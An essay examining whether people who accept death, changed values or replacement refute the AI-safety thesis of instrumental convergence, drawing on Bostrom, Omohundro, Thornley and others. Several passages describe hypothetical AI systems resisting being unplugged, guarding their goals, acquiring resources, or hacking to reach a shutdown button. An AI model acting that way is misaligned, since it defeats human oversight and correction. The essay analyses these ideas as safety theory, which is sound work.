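# Do people who accept death, replacement or the end of human values refute instrumental convergence?

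## What instrumental convergence claims, and what would count against it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that intelligent agents with different aims have reason to seek some of the same things. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to breed roses both have reason to stay alive, to keep their current aims, and to acquire money, energy and tools, because these things help with either aim. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in papers published in 2008 and 2012. Both were writing about artificial intelligence, and people who fear that AI systems might one day take power from humanity still rely heavily on the idea.

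The thesis is about intelligent agents in general, though, and some people do not seem to fit it. People die for strangers or for a cause. They have children knowing that parenthood will change what they care about, or they turn down money and public office. A few would welcome AI systems replacing humanity, and a few accept a future where nothing is left that cares about what humans value. Whether such people refute instrumental convergence depends on how strong a claim it is.

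A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. If a woman buys a plane ticket to visit her sister, the visit is a final goal, or close to one, and the ticket is an instrumental goal. If a friend offers to drive her, she no longer needs the ticket. A goal can also be both final and instrumental. Most people want to live for the sake of living, but they also need to be alive to finish the novel or see their children through school. Instrumental convergence concerns only the instrumental reason to stay alive, which an agent could have even if it didn't value life for its own sake.

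### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a number of "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He gave the example of a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) argued that such a robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would try to prevent anyone from unplugging it, even though nobody had told it to protect itself, because an unplugged robot plays no more chess, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard. It would try to rewrite its software, because a faster algorithm would improve every later game. It would guard its goals while doing so, because a change to them would turn all its later efforts to some other end. It would also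 try to acquire more space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal.

But he listed three exceptions, circumstances in which a system might do well to change its own goals. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict can give itself the goal of taking revenge even when doing so would leave it worse off, and let its opponent see the change in order to deter it.

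Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. He wrote that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at choosing means to one's goals, whatever they are. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who plans prudently, except that he never minds the prospect of agony on a future Tuesday. Bostrom is willing to count that man as highly intelligent. On this definition, an odd goal doesn't count against an agent's intelligence, which is important when the agents are people with odd goals.

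He names five convergent goals:

- Self-preservation. An agent that is still around later can do more for a goal that lies in the future.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals from changing. An agent that comes to want something else will stop working for what it wants now.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions, whatever the decisions are about.
- Technological perfection. Better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent is after.
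- Resource acquisition. Matter and energy, or money among people, can serve almost any project.

None of the five holds unconditionally, and Bostrom takes several of the conditions from human life. Someone with good advisers has less need to be clever herself. The hand-loom weavers who opposed the mechanical loom may have judged their interests correctly, since it was going to make their skills worthless. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet filing taxes is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies because people who fail to do it run into trouble that gets in the way of much else they want.

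### Two claims in one sentence

Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what agents will probably do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims. The usefulness claim (Thorstad's "Goal Realization") is that the convergent goals would help most agents in most situations. The prediction (his "Goal Pursuit") is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue those goals.

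The prediction is harder to establish, because agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the rest to one of them. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him get many things he wants, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The usefulness claim is true of him and money, but the prediction that he will take whatever money he can get is false. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly concludes that there is some truth in calling power a convergent goal, but that this may be of little help in prediction.

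Thorstad wants his monthly salary, so he does pursue money, but only to a limited extent. He argues that the fears about AI follow only from a far stronger form of the thesis, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", in which many agents would pursue such goals far enough to permanently disempower humanity. A person who likes a comfortable income but has no wish to rule the world is a reason to doubt that stronger claim, but is not evidence against the prediction that agents tend to pursue such goals.

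The usefulness claim and the prediction both cover a wide range of agents, so one exception refutes neither. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel sometimes. A woman with a full tank who is driving two streets to the dentist won't stop for fuel, but she doesn't refute the generalisation. In the same way, a single hero who dies for others or a single monk who owns nothing doesn't refute instrumental convergence.

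The universal version of the claim is that every rational agent wants to survive, and one rational agent with no wish to survive would refute it. Bostrom's own paper gives a reason to think such an agent is possible. Alongside instrumental convergence, he defends an "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a brilliant agent could have the final goal of ceasing to exist, and it would have no use for a long life. The space of possible minds is also very large, so a statement about all of them has many chances to be false. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, accordingly limits the claim to "a default or a majority of cases, not a universal generalization".

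Some statements of the thesis are less careful. Bostrom's definition refers to "many intelligent agents", but just before it he writes "almost any intelligent agent". Omohundro (2007) promised "specific universal drives" in his website notice for *The Basic AI Drives*, although the abstract below it allows for "some exceptional systems". A few human exceptions are a good argument against "universal", a weaker one against "almost any", and hardly any argument against "many".

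To refute the usefulness claim, a critic has to show that, for a broad range of goals, some better plan leaves out survival or resources. Arbital's entry tests the claim by taking a great many goals, asking which plan would serve each one best, and checking whether nearly all of those plans include the supposedly convergent step. A step can help without being part of the best plan, just as a $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco but is not the best choice when another seller offers one for $400. One life story cannot refute the usefulness claim, though it can suggest where to look. The formal work so far gives the critic only mixed support. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even random desires bias an instrumentally rational agent towards certain choices, including those that preserve its desires. People who accept death, replacement or the end of human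 values are much more direct evidence against the prediction, provided there are enough of them.

### Humans as a test

Omohundro himself appealed to human behaviour. He said in his talk that it is hopeless to try to keep AI systems from improving themselves because self-improvement is something like a force of nature, and he mentioned that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) used the same kind of evidence against him in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

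They divide Omohundro's thesis into two claims. The weak claim is that a generic AI design could end up with the drives, and the strong claim is that it very likely would. They accept the weak claim as nearly certain, because Omohundro shows step by step how a system with one harmless goal could develop all the drives just by getting better at that goal. To test the strong claim, they consider humans as possible counterexamples. If an AI system could have any motivation that a human has, then humans ought to show the drives too, and a great many do not. People seldom try to improve their rationality, and some avoid it on principle. The Puritan John Cotton, for example, thought that learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. Others give up some mental sharpness for other pleasures, and many reject high-powered careers. People who don't want to improve themselves must count against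 the thesis if those who do count in its favour.

Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the strong claim needs an extra assumption, not that Omohundro was wrong. The assumption could be either that superintelligent AI systems would have different motives from a large part of the human race, or that ordinary people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. They find this plausible but see no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper. They also give reasons why an agent might choose not to become fully rational. They suggest a more modest use for the thesis, as a description of simplified agents, much as supply and demand curves describe simplified buyers and sellers. Used this way, an exception needs explaining, and the model can be useful even where it is wrong.

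A reader objected to the case study in the online comments. On Omohundro's account, rationality is an instrumental good and pleasure is a final one, so an agent who gives up some rationality for pleasure is using an instrumental good as intended. The commenter compared this to earning money in order to spend it on things we want. It would be strange to say that someone who pays for a trip to Tahiti can't have earned the money for that. The commenter also thought that human circumstances might explain much of the rest. Learning takes a lot of time and effort, and people have short lives and even shorter productive lives, so a person who stops studying may be serving her goals quite well.

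This reply successfully defends the usefulness claim, since spending money on a holiday doesn't make money any less useful. But Armstrong and colleagues were targeting the claim that the drives will very likely show up in behaviour. That claim would lead to poor predictions if most agents traded away their convergent goods at the first opportunity, even if each trade was sensible. The example also works partly because the traveller earned the money first. Someone who never wanted to earn any is a harder case, because the reply covers her only if she wanted something else more.

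### Five explanations

There may have been. But a competing final goal is only one of several reasons why a person might fail to pursue something that helps nearly everybody else. At least five explanations are compatible with the usefulness claim:

- An unusual final goal. A man turns down an inheritance because owning next to nothing is, for him, the point of life.
- An unusual situation. A hiker three days from the nearest road refuses a gift of tinned food, because she could not carry it and still cover the distance.
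- An unusual belief. A woman stops paying into her pension because she is certain that the world will end in the spring.
- A failure of instrumental rationality. A man who badly wants to retire early means to open a savings account every month and never does.
- Conduct not guided by outcomes. A customer hands back the extra change because it is not his, without a thought for what the money could do.

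Some of these cases have counterparts among imagined machines. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* includes a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which matches the heir's case. It also includes a pair of AI systems with the same goals, where the weaker one may do best to destroy itself so that the stronger can act freely. Only the situation is unusual in that example. The reasoning behind convergence does not apply to the customer, because it concerns agents that choose actions for their results, as Arbital makes clear. Passengers, for example, buy plane tickets because they want to arrive somewhere, and have no separate urge to buy tickets.

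In all five cases the thing refused would still help most people get most of what they want, so the usefulness claim still holds. The prediction is more open to counterexamples, because it is about what agents do. If a large share of people had final goals like the heir's, or never carried out their plans, or followed rules and habits without considering the results, an observer who expected them to pursue the convergent goals would often be wrong. Odd beliefs and situations tend to make the prediction wrong for a shorter time. The hiker will take the food once she reaches the road, and the woman without a pension may well start paying in again when summer comes.

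With five explanations to choose from, a defender of the thesis could explain away anything. The defender could say, for example, that anyone who refuses a convergent goal must have an unusual final goal of refusing it. That explanation is worthless unless there is some sign of the final goal apart from the refusal. Often there is one, and it differs from case to case. The man without a savings account regrets it and would thank anyone who set up the transfer for him, while the heir has no regrets. The customer would hand back the change whatever the cashier meant to do with it, but the hiker's answer depends entirely on how far she still has to walk. A person who showed none of these signs would be a problem for the thesis. She would have ordinary aims and circumstances, hold sound beliefs, reason well about means and ends, and act for the sake of results, yet still see no use in survival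 or resources. One such person would not refute the usefulness claim or the prediction, but she would be the right kind of evidence against both.

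## People who give up their lives, or do not want them prolonged

Survival has the best-known exceptions of the five convergent goals. Towns put up statues to people who gave up their lives, and many healthy people say they wouldn't want to live much longer than their grandparents did. Whether these people are also exceptions to the thesis depends on why survival is useful.

### Why most goals give a reason to stay alive

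Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal lies some way in the future has a reason to survive, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it does. This holds even if the agent doesn't value being alive for its own sake. Suppose its goal is to cover a bare hillside with oaks. If it is still around in ten years, it can replace the saplings that died.

A goal gives an agent a reason to survive only if the goal extends into the future and survival makes it more likely to be achieved. Someone whose only wish is to hear tonight's concert gets no reason from that wish to be alive tomorrow. The benefit of survival is the probability that the goal comes about if the agent lives, minus the probability that it comes about if the agent dies. This difference is positive for most goals on most days, because an agent can work towards its goal only while alive, but when it is negative the same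 reasoning favours death.

Suppose a parent's only goal is that her child survives, and the child is trapped in a flooding cellar. If she goes in, she will die, but the child will have a 0.9 chance of living. If she stays out, she will live, but the child's chance will be 0.3. Her survival is worth 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 to her goal, so she should go in. On almost any other day, the same goal gives her a reason to stay alive. If the child has a 0.98 chance of reaching adulthood with a living parent and a 0.95 chance without one, the difference of 0.03 is a good reason to wear a seat belt and see a doctor about chest pain. Staying alive also means she can rescue the child if the cellar ever floods.

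Real parents want other things besides their child's survival. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that survival can help with one of an agent's final goals without helping with the whole set, and what the agent should do then depends on how it weighs those goals. Suppose the child's survival is worth 1 to the parent and everything else she would get from living is worth *w*. Going in is then worth 0.9 to her and staying out is worth 0.3 + *w*, so she should go in whenever *w* is below 0.6. She could care about the rest of her life more than half as much as she cares about her child's survival and still go in, so her death would not show that she placed little value on her life.

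Dying also sets a goal back less when others will carry on with it. Bostrom makes a related point that a software agent able to copy itself may not need any particular copy to last, so long as something with its goals does. People can't copy themselves, but a member of a large resistance movement can expect her comrades to continue the fight, whereas a lone inventor's project probably ends when he dies. Close groups are therefore a natural place to look for self-sacrifice that serves a goal.

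### Dying for one's group

A parent who is ready to die rescuing her child from a cellar would stop at the door if she heard that a neighbour had already got the child out. Someone who went in anyway would not be giving her life as a means to the child's survival. So it matters whether people who are willing to die for others would still be willing if their deaths made no difference.

Swann and colleagues (2010) came close to testing this in *Dying and Killing for One's Group*. They studied "identity fusion", a feeling of oneness with a group. The participants, all Spaniards, chose from five drawings of a small circle (the self) and a larger one (the group), with more and more overlap, to show their relationship to Spain. Those who chose the drawing with the self entirely inside the group counted as fused. They made up 38.3% of participants across the four experiments.

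The participants then answered versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people. In these versions they could give up their own lives.

| What the participant could die to do | Participants | Fused participants who chose to die | Others who chose to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save five Spaniards | 62 | 75.0% | 23.7% |
| Save five Europeans, who could also be saved by killing one Spaniard | 207 | 63.1% | 23.6% |
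| Save five Europeans or five Americans, on separate tracks | 66 | 88.0% | 9.8% |
| Kill five terrorists, in place of another Spaniard who was about to jump | 171 | 62.7% | 3.6% |

The experiments about saving people fit the parent's case fairly well, because fused participants were willing to die for particular people. When one trolley threatened five Europeans and another threatened five Americans, 22 of the 25 fused participants chose to die for the Europeans and none for the Americans. Someone who simply welcomed a heroic death would have had no reason to prefer one group. Dislike of Americans doesn't seem to explain the preference either, because fused participants were no more prejudiced against them than other participants were.

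The terrorist experiment is harder to interpret. Swann and colleagues asked participants to imagine standing on a footbridge in Madrid just after the train bombings of 11 March 2004. Another Spaniard is about to jump in front of a train, which will then change tracks and kill the fleeing terrorists. The participant can let him jump or push him aside and jump instead. Since the terrorists die either way, Swann and colleagues conclude that fused people want to take part personally even when this serves no utilitarian purpose.

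But the choice also determines whether the other man lives. Five terrorists and one Spaniard die either way, and by pushing the man aside the participant saves him. Anyone who cares more about a compatriot's life than about their own would do the same. The experiment in which participants could save five Europeans by killing one Spaniard also suggests this motive, since 53 fused participants chose to die themselves and only 4 chose to kill the Spaniard. In a better test, something other than a person would be about to divert the train, so the participant's death would save nobody. Some people might jump even then because they want to be the ones who avenge Madrid, but that is an unusual final goal, and they can achieve it only by dying.

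All of this evidence comes from people saying online what they would do, when nobody was in danger. Swann and colleagues also didn't vary the odds, so their results don't show whether fused people would die for a one in a hundred chance of saving the five.

Later work suggests that calculation plays a small part. In *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Swann and colleagues (2014) argued from seven further investigations that strongly fused people react emotionally to the plight of their fellow members, and that this emotion motivates the decision to die for them. Weakly fused people don't have this reaction, and their first impulse is to save themselves. But an emotional decision can still be a good way to achieve a goal. Fear makes people run out of burning buildings, which is usually the right thing to do. If fused people feel this emotion because their friends are in danger, and stop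 feeling it once their friends are safe, they are responding to outcomes whether or not they calculate.

### Sacred values

The anthropologist Scott Atran goes further, writing that sacred values, such as devotion to God or to a collective cause, inspire "non-rational exertions independent of likely outcomes" (Library of Social Science, 2016). If he is right, people who die for a cause are like the customer who hands back the extra change, and the reasoning behind instrumental convergence doesn't describe them.

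Some of the evidence comes from *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007), which reports experiments with Palestinians and Israelis on compromises over issues they considered sacred. Adding a material incentive to compromise increased violent opposition, although someone bargaining in the ordinary way should like a deal better with money added. Violent opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

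People who refuse to trade something can still care about outcomes. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, a set of six studies about gun rights, measures sacred values by having participants rate their agreement with statements such as "My position on gun control is non-negotiable". A father would say the same about his daughter's safety and refuse to trade it for money, yet he cares a great deal about how things turn out for her.

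That explains why an incentive might fail, but in these experiments offering one made matters worse. The participants may have taken the offer as an insult, or as a sign that the other side thought it could buy them. Either way, they were reacting to what the offer meant. They also reacted to what their opponents gave up, which suggests that some parts of a deal could move them. Ginges and colleagues give good evidence that money is the wrong thing to offer for a sacred value, but they don't show that people with sacred values would fight just as hard if they knew that fighting would damage the cause.

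Brain imaging gives Atran's view some support. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019) describes an experiment in Barcelona in which supporters of a radical Islamist group had their brains scanned while they rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. For sacred values, the researchers saw less activity in several regions that earlier work had linked to calculating consequences. We would expect this of people who don't weigh the consequences at all, but also of people who weighed them years ago and regard the matter as closed. I don't need to work out the pros and cons of robbing my neighbour each time I pass his house, and the same could be true of someone who decided long ago what he would die for.

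In two studies reported in *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, reminding participants of their own mortality made them more receptive to the argument that violent reprisals were just, but no more receptive to the argument that they would be useful. The participants were supporting violence by others, not offering to die themselves. Still, the result is some evidence that thoughts of death can push people away from weighing costs and benefits, whereas a simple reading of the self-preservation argument might suggest the opposite.

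*The biology of cultural conflict* recounts that Darwin came to think groups with many members willing to sacrifice themselves would do better in competition with other groups. If he was right, a willingness to die can spread because it helps the group, even among people who never think about that benefit. The benefit to the group therefore wouldn't show that the martyr chose self-sacrifice as a means to an end.

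### Which desires give a reason to go on living

Some people die for a cause they care about deeply, but others seem to want nothing that a longer life would give them. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed one such case in his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*, named after a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. She is bored and cold, and everything that could happen to a woman of her character has happened to her. In the end she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

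Williams distinguishes two sorts of desire. A man's desire for a decent dinner tonight is conditional on his being alive tonight, and he wouldn't stay alive for the sake of the dinner. A woman's desire to finish writing her history of the town is part of what makes her want to be alive next year, so it doesn't assume that she will be. Williams calls desires like hers "categorical", and he thinks they are what gives a person reason to go on living.

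A categorical desire is close to what Bostrom means by a final goal that extends into the future. His other condition also applies, so the desire gives its owner a reason to live only if living would help satisfy it. The parent at the cellar, for example, dies because of a very strong categorical desire.

An agent whose desires are all conditional on being alive has no instrumental reason to survive, however well it reasons. If an old man wants only to be comfortable for as long as he lives, his death would not frustrate that desire. One such man is no counterexample to the usefulness claim, but a world full of people like him would be a serious problem for the prediction. Williams thought that an endless life would bring anyone with a fixed character to Elina's condition. The philosopher John Martin Fischer has replied that people can enjoy some pleasures, such as music and good food, repeatedly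 without tiring of them. The thesis doesn't depend on who is right about very long lives, because most people at eighty still have things they want to finish.

### Refusing treatment and refusing extra years

People who refuse medical treatment usually still have categorical desires. A woman with advanced cancer may turn down more chemotherapy because it would use up most of the weeks it might add, and she wants to spend her time at home with her grandchildren. She would probably accept a pill that gave her the same weeks without making her sick. Survival is useful to her because of what she can do with it, and chemotherapy would add little time that she could use.

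A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may accept every other treatment and want very much to recover. If he refuses because he expects God to reward him with eternal life, his belief explains the refusal, and he is pursuing a kind of survival. If he would refuse even without expecting a reward, because God forbids transfusions, he is following a rule. Neither he nor the woman with cancer has found that staying alive is useless for getting what they want.

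Other people are healthy but don't want a much longer life. A man might turn down a treatment that would slow his ageing and let him live to 120. At first sight, he is refusing decades of survival, which is supposed to help with nearly every goal.

But he may still hope to reach 90 and look after his heart to get there, in which case he wants survival up to a point. His refusal may also depend on what he expects the extra years to be like. If he pictures thirty years of frailty, he is refusing years in which he could do much less for his goals, and he might accept the treatment if it also kept him healthy in mind and body. If he would refuse even then, because he has already done everything he wanted to do, he is closer to Williams's heroine.

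### Suicide

Suicide may look like the clearest counterexample, because the person seems to want the one thing that would end all her other projects. It matters whether the wish lasts, because a passing wish to be dead reflects the crisis more than what she wants from life, while a settled one would be an unusual final goal.

The great majority of people who survive self-harm do not later die by suicide. But their risk stays far higher than other people's for years, which is a strong reason to take any episode seriously.

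Survival alone doesn't show what a person wants. Some people who harm themselves have no wish to die, and some who survive may go on wishing they were dead without acting on it. Nobody can ask the people who died the first time, and their wishes may have been more settled. Even so, the later lives of survivors fit the view that many suicidal crises pass. A person in such a crisis often wants unbearable pain to stop and believes that only death will stop it. That belief is very often wrong, and people who get help can find that the things they cared about matter again. Such a crisis therefore involves an unusual belief, or a failure to reason well under great distress, and doesn't support the idea that survival would have been useless to the person.

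This explanation does not fit every case. Some terminally ill people ask for an assisted death calmly, over many months, and with a good understanding of their prospects. They are more like Williams's heroine, who had run out of things she wanted to do, except that they have run out of things they can still do.

### Agents that prefer to be shut down

Philosophers who work on AI have studied a simplified version of the agent that would rather not exist. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an artificial agent with a shutdown button that humans can press. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability *g*. Trying to prevent the press lowers that probability to *f*, and trying to cause it raises the probability to *h*.

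*P* is what the agent expects if someone presses the button, and *U* is what it expects otherwise. Each action is a gamble between *P* and *U*. Leaving the button alone gives *gP* + (1 − *g*)*U*, and trying to cause the press gives *hP* + (1 − *h*)*U*. Thornley assumes that an agent that prefers *P* to *U* also prefers any gamble that makes *P* more likely. Since *h* is the largest of the three probabilities, an agent that prefers to be shut down will reliably try to cause the press. For the same reason, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent it.

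The proof needs several other conditions, such as that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. The most interesting condition for the human cases is that the agent must not care about manipulating the button in itself. Plenty of old people say they are ready to die, and mean it, but would never hasten their deaths because they think it would be wrong. Thornley's theorem doesn't apply to them, because they care about what they do as well as what happens. Their inaction therefore doesn't show that they want to live longer.

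The theorem works equally well in both directions, so it doesn't establish which preference is more common. Establishing that would take something like Bostrom's argument that most goals are more likely to be achieved if the agent is still there. Thorstad shows how easily the preference can change even when the goals do not. He adds a step to Thornley's model in which a human can ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that something terrible may happen if the agent carries on, so an agent that wants to avoid such outcomes may now prefer to stop. The agent is in much the same position as the parent who has just heard that the cellar is flooding.

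Thornley also shows why it is hard to be indifferent between a short life and a long one. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. In either a short life or a long one, it discovers between zero and five facts, and it prefers more to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are transitive and it can rank any two options as better, worse or equally good, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of those pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, adding one fact to either life makes it prefer that life. Someone who says that living to 90 or to 120 is all the same to her, and doesn't change her mind when offered one more good year, probably isn't indifferent in this sense. More likely, she has no ranking of the two lives.

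Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose deliberately building the agent that prefers *P*. Its only final goal would be its own shutdown, and its designers would put obstacles in the way. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the system access to the button in return for useful work. A system that couldn't hack would do the work, but if it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down before using that skill to do harm.

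Goldstein and Robinson argue that such a system would avoid some of the behaviour that makes convergent goals dangerous. A system that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may go on counting, checking and gathering resources for ever. A system that wants to be shut down can't go on checking after it has succeeded. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, at least if shutdown means that it no longer exists, because anything still thinking knows it hasn't been shut down.

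Even an agent that wants to be shut down has uses for the convergent goals until that happens. Goldstein and Robinson think a straightforward attempt at shutdown would usually be more reliable than disempowering humans first, but a system could have a reason to disempower them if it feared they might block its attempt and never give it another. A system that wanted only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while it was off. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, warns that an agent seeking shutdown may gather power while it can't shut itself down, possibly so that it can. He suggests putting the shutdown button just behind a weak inner barrier, so that any dangerous ability would let the system reach it quickly, with a much stronger outer barrier between the system and the world.

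An agent can reject survival as an end and still need it for a while as a means. For example, a patient who goes to court for the right to an assisted death needs money and a good lawyer, and she has to live long enough to get a ruling.

### How far these cases count against the thesis

The parent who dies for her child is not evidence against the usefulness claim or the prediction. She has an ordinary goal, which gives her a reason to look after herself except when she must die to save the child. Most of the fused participants seem to be like her, with a nation in place of a child, but confirming this would take an experiment in which their deaths saved nobody.

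People with sacred values are a better case for the critic. Some of them may fight and die without regard to the results, and an observer who expected them to protect themselves would then be wrong, perhaps for their whole lives. That counts against the prediction but not against the usefulness claim, because ignoring what he could have done by living doesn't show that a martyr could have done nothing.

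A woman who refuses chemotherapy objects to the kind of life it would give her, and a man who would rather not reach 120 may have a similar objection. But if he wants 90 good years and no more, his preference is evidence against a stronger claim than instrumental convergence, namely that people will want as much life as they can get. Suicide during a passing crisis is weak evidence against either claim, because people who survive such a crisis often come to want other things again, and they need to be alive to get them.

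That leaves people who have no categorical desires, or none they could still act on. Survival is of no instrumental use to them, even though they may reason well and have accurate beliefs. They refute the claim that every rational agent has a reason to survive. But they are exceptions because of what they want, and Bostrom's argument never applied to an agent that wants nothing from the future.

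## People who let their own values change

Almost everyone wants something from the future, but surviving may not be enough to get it. An agent that wants to see a bare hillside covered with oaks also has to keep wanting oaks, since surviving for ten years helps little if it comes to prefer car parks in the second year. Bostrom therefore counts goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals, among the convergent goals. Yet people seem to guard their goals far less carefully than their lives.

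### Why an agent would guard its goals

The risk that its goals will change gives an agent a reason to protect them now, though Bostrom restricts this argument to final goals. The oak planter, for example, should drop its instrumental goal of watering by hand as soon as it learns of a better method. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, apply the argument to a machine that wants to make paperclips and considers whether to want thumbtacks instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will probably keep wanting paperclips.

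Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival. An agent that wants to plant oaks can die and still leave a successor that wants the same thing, but if it survives and comes to want car parks instead, it may start pulling up saplings. He suggests that for software that can copy itself, keeping the same goals might be a key part of what survival means. People seem to have the opposite priorities, which he attributes to most of us wanting to live for its own sake. Some people might still put their values first. For example, a member of the resistance might rather be shot than survive as a willing informer.

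Yudkowsky's standard illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be killed and knows he would kill people if he took the pill, so he refuses it.

Parfit describes someone who knows his values may change and makes it hard for his older self to act on different ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian nobleman of the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants. In case his ideals fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

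Other people take smaller precautions against changes in their own values. A novice takes vows in front of the whole monastery, and a donor puts his money in a trust in case he becomes less generous with age.

### Goals that matter only while someone has them

The examples of Gandhi and the nobleman make the argument look more general than it is. Both men care about what happens to other people, who would still be harmed if the men stopped caring. But many desires are what Parfit calls conditional on their own persistence, meaning that people want them fulfilled only if they still have them when the time comes. In Parfit's example, a man who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if he still feels like it then. A ten-year-old who hopes to drive trains doesn't want to make his forty-year-old self drive them if he has lost interest. The desire for a decent dinner in Williams's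 essay is similar. Nobody has an instrumental reason to protect such a desire, because losing it leaves nothing unfulfilled.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go much further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep any of its goals. On their view, an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a necessary means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time it fails to act. For example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She doesn't refuse any cake while she has the goal of eating it.

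A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied with a different case. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic argued that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

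Southan answered a similar objection about Ronya by saying that an agent can judge the future by its present goal and still treat a later failure as irrelevant, if it won't have the goal by then. But this assumes the agent wants the goal achieved only if it still has that goal later. That seems right for cake, but it is wrong for the nobleman, who wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he still cares about them in twenty years, and for Marian if she simply wants a blue wall. Even if Southan and his co-authors were right about every goal, they would have shown only that dropping a goal is permissible. Keeping it would still usually help to achieve it, so the usefulness claim would survive, although the prediction that agents will keep their goals would lose some of its support. The bias towards keeping desires that Gallow found supports that prediction.

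Another commenter put the disagreement in symbols. Let *V*₀ be the agent's values now, *V*ₜ its values at a later time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises the expected sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) judges every later moment by its present values, so it will guard them. An agent that maximises the expected sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) instead uses whatever values it has at each moment, so it would immediately give itself very easy goals if it could.

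People don't fit either formula well. Most would presumably refuse a drug that made them ecstatic about gravel and indifferent to their families. If they cared only about satisfying whatever desires they ended up with, they would have no reason to refuse. But they also knowingly accept changes that an agent judging everything by *V*₀ would examine with great suspicion.

### Parents, students and vampires

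Bostrom's own example is a person deciding whether to have a child. She may predict that she will come to value the child for its own sake, even though she doesn't particularly value her future child now, or even like children in general. She therefore expects her final goals to change, but decides to have the child anyway.

Suppose she is a violinist who wants to record a set of sonatas. She gives herself a 0.8 chance of doing it if she stays childless and a 0.5 chance if she becomes a mother, mostly because she expects to care less about the sonatas. If the recording is worth 1 to her and motherhood is worth *v*, she should have the child only if 0.5 + *v* > 0.8, so *v* must be more than 0.3. An agent that judges by its present goals has to work out *v* from what it values now, so the love she will feel in five years counts only to the extent that she already values the prospect of feeling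 it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that anyone could work out *v*. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that having a first child can teach a person things that no description could have taught her and change what she cares about most, so she can't assess the outcome by imagining it. Paul compares this to an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that it's wonderful, but they are vampires now. Paul suggests that a person can reasonably accept such an offer if she wants to discover what her new life and preferences will be like.

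Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), discusses people who set out to acquire a value. A student who finds classical music dull might take a course in it because she suspects she is missing something. She wants to love the music for itself, unlike a salesman who studies opera to please his clients. But she can't fully explain why it deserves her love, since she would already need to appreciate it to see why. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value she has only begun to grasp.

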